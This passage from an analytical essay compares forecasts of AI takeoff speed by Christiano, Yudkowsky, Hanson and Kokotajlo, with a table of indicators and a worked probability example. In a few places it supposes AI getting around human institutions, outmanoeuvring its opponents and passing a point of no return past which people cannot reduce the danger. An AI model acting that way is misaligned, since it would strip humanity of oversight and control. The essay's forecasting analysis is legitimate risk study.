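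He also expects people and AI to produce more together than they would separately, which would bring some growth forward and make the takeoff slower. A reader who replied to him thinks this effect is small enough to ignore. Construction would also slow the takeoff, and Binder expects the first doubling of output to take several years.

Christiano's test measures how suddenly world growth speeds up, not where the growth happens. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows fivefold in four years while output everywhere else stays the same. World output doubles, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though the country ends up with 62.5% of the total. A slow takeoff would therefore be evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast but not necessarily for Hanson's.

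### Whether growth would give any warning

Yudkowsky rejects the test because he expects no sign in output until it is too late. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange about the essay, he says he mainly expects growth of 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. He says world output "wants to stay on a track" because laws and institutions limit how much early AI can change it. For example, people can already design a vaccine in a day, but approving and distributing it takes most of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely speed up the process. He expects growth to leave its track only when an AI can get around the institutions altogether.

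Christiano expects an AI slightly weaker than the decisive one to have nearly as large an effect. Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but far less than 10% of humanity's impact. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because a difference between the two cases doesn't show that AI will develop smoothly.

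The record since 2021 partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Companies earn large sums from AI that is still worse than people at many jobs, as Christiano expected. But world growth is still 3.1%, and Yudkowsky never denied that early AI could be profitable.

Kokotajlo argues that the decisive events might not show up in world product, even if AI develops gradually. He is concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Better AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two may require different abilities, and one may happen sooner than the other. He imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for every hour of thought. It would be too expensive to transform the economy, but it might still outmanoeuvre its opponents.

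Kokotajlo offers European expansion as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world growth didn't take off until about 1850. This shows that power can shift long before growth does. It is weaker evidence that a region can outgrow the world, because Europeans made these gains mostly by conquest. Christiano remained unconvinced, telling Kokotajlo that companies can bring AI products to market much faster than earlier inventions, so AI should speed up the economy before much better versions arrive.

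### Readings to watch

If Kokotajlo is right, forecasters who wait for world product to accelerate may learn too late. Some other measurements would change sooner.

| Reading | Evidence for shared growth | Evidence for a part outgrowing the rest | When people could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for open models to match the best closed ones, now about 3 to 8 months | Shrinks as progress speeds up | Exceeds a year, or stays the same while progress becomes several times faster | Within months of each major release |
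| AI revenue | Spreads across many firms and countries | Keeps multiplying, mostly at one firm | Quarterly; about $1 trillion a year by late 2028 if it triples annually |
| Computing power | Rivals' share rises | One company or country gains a growing majority | Yearly |
| Growth in the leading country | Others speed up soon afterwards | Its lead lasts through several of its own doublings | Yearly; the bet ends in 2033 |
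| World growth | Reaches 19% a year, with most countries taking part | Accelerates while most countries do not | From about 2029; a four-year doubling that began in 2027 would end in 2030 |

Christiano thinks AI revenue before any transformation is probably the most important unknown, and that a slow takeoff is very likely if that revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars. Starting from Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annual rate of nearly $120 billion in late 2026, revenue that tripled every year would reach that level in about 2031. Even at that pace, AI would add less than two percentage points to world growth in 2029, so normal world growth before then is weak evidence against a coming acceleration. It also doesn't help in choosing between Hanson, Yudkowsky and Vinding, since all three expect normal growth for now.

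A gap between countries can also open even when growth eventually spreads. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) reports that output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although industrial technology eventually reached Mali. So 15% annual growth in the United States early on would not refute Hanson. If the rest of the world grew 3%, one such year would raise the US share of world output at comparable prices only from 15% to about 16.5%.

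The mixture shows roughly how far good evidence should move a forecast. Suppose w is 20% and p_mode is 40%, and a forecaster then sees evidence that is five times as likely if AI is starting a new growth mode as if it isn't. Output per person growing by 15% in a year might qualify. The odds of a new mode rise from 1:4 to 5:4, so w becomes 56%, and the chance that one part outgrows the world rises from 9% to about 23%. If followers were also catching up faster as the leader sped up, p_mode should fall. If it fell to 25%, the chance that one part outgrows the world would be about 14%.
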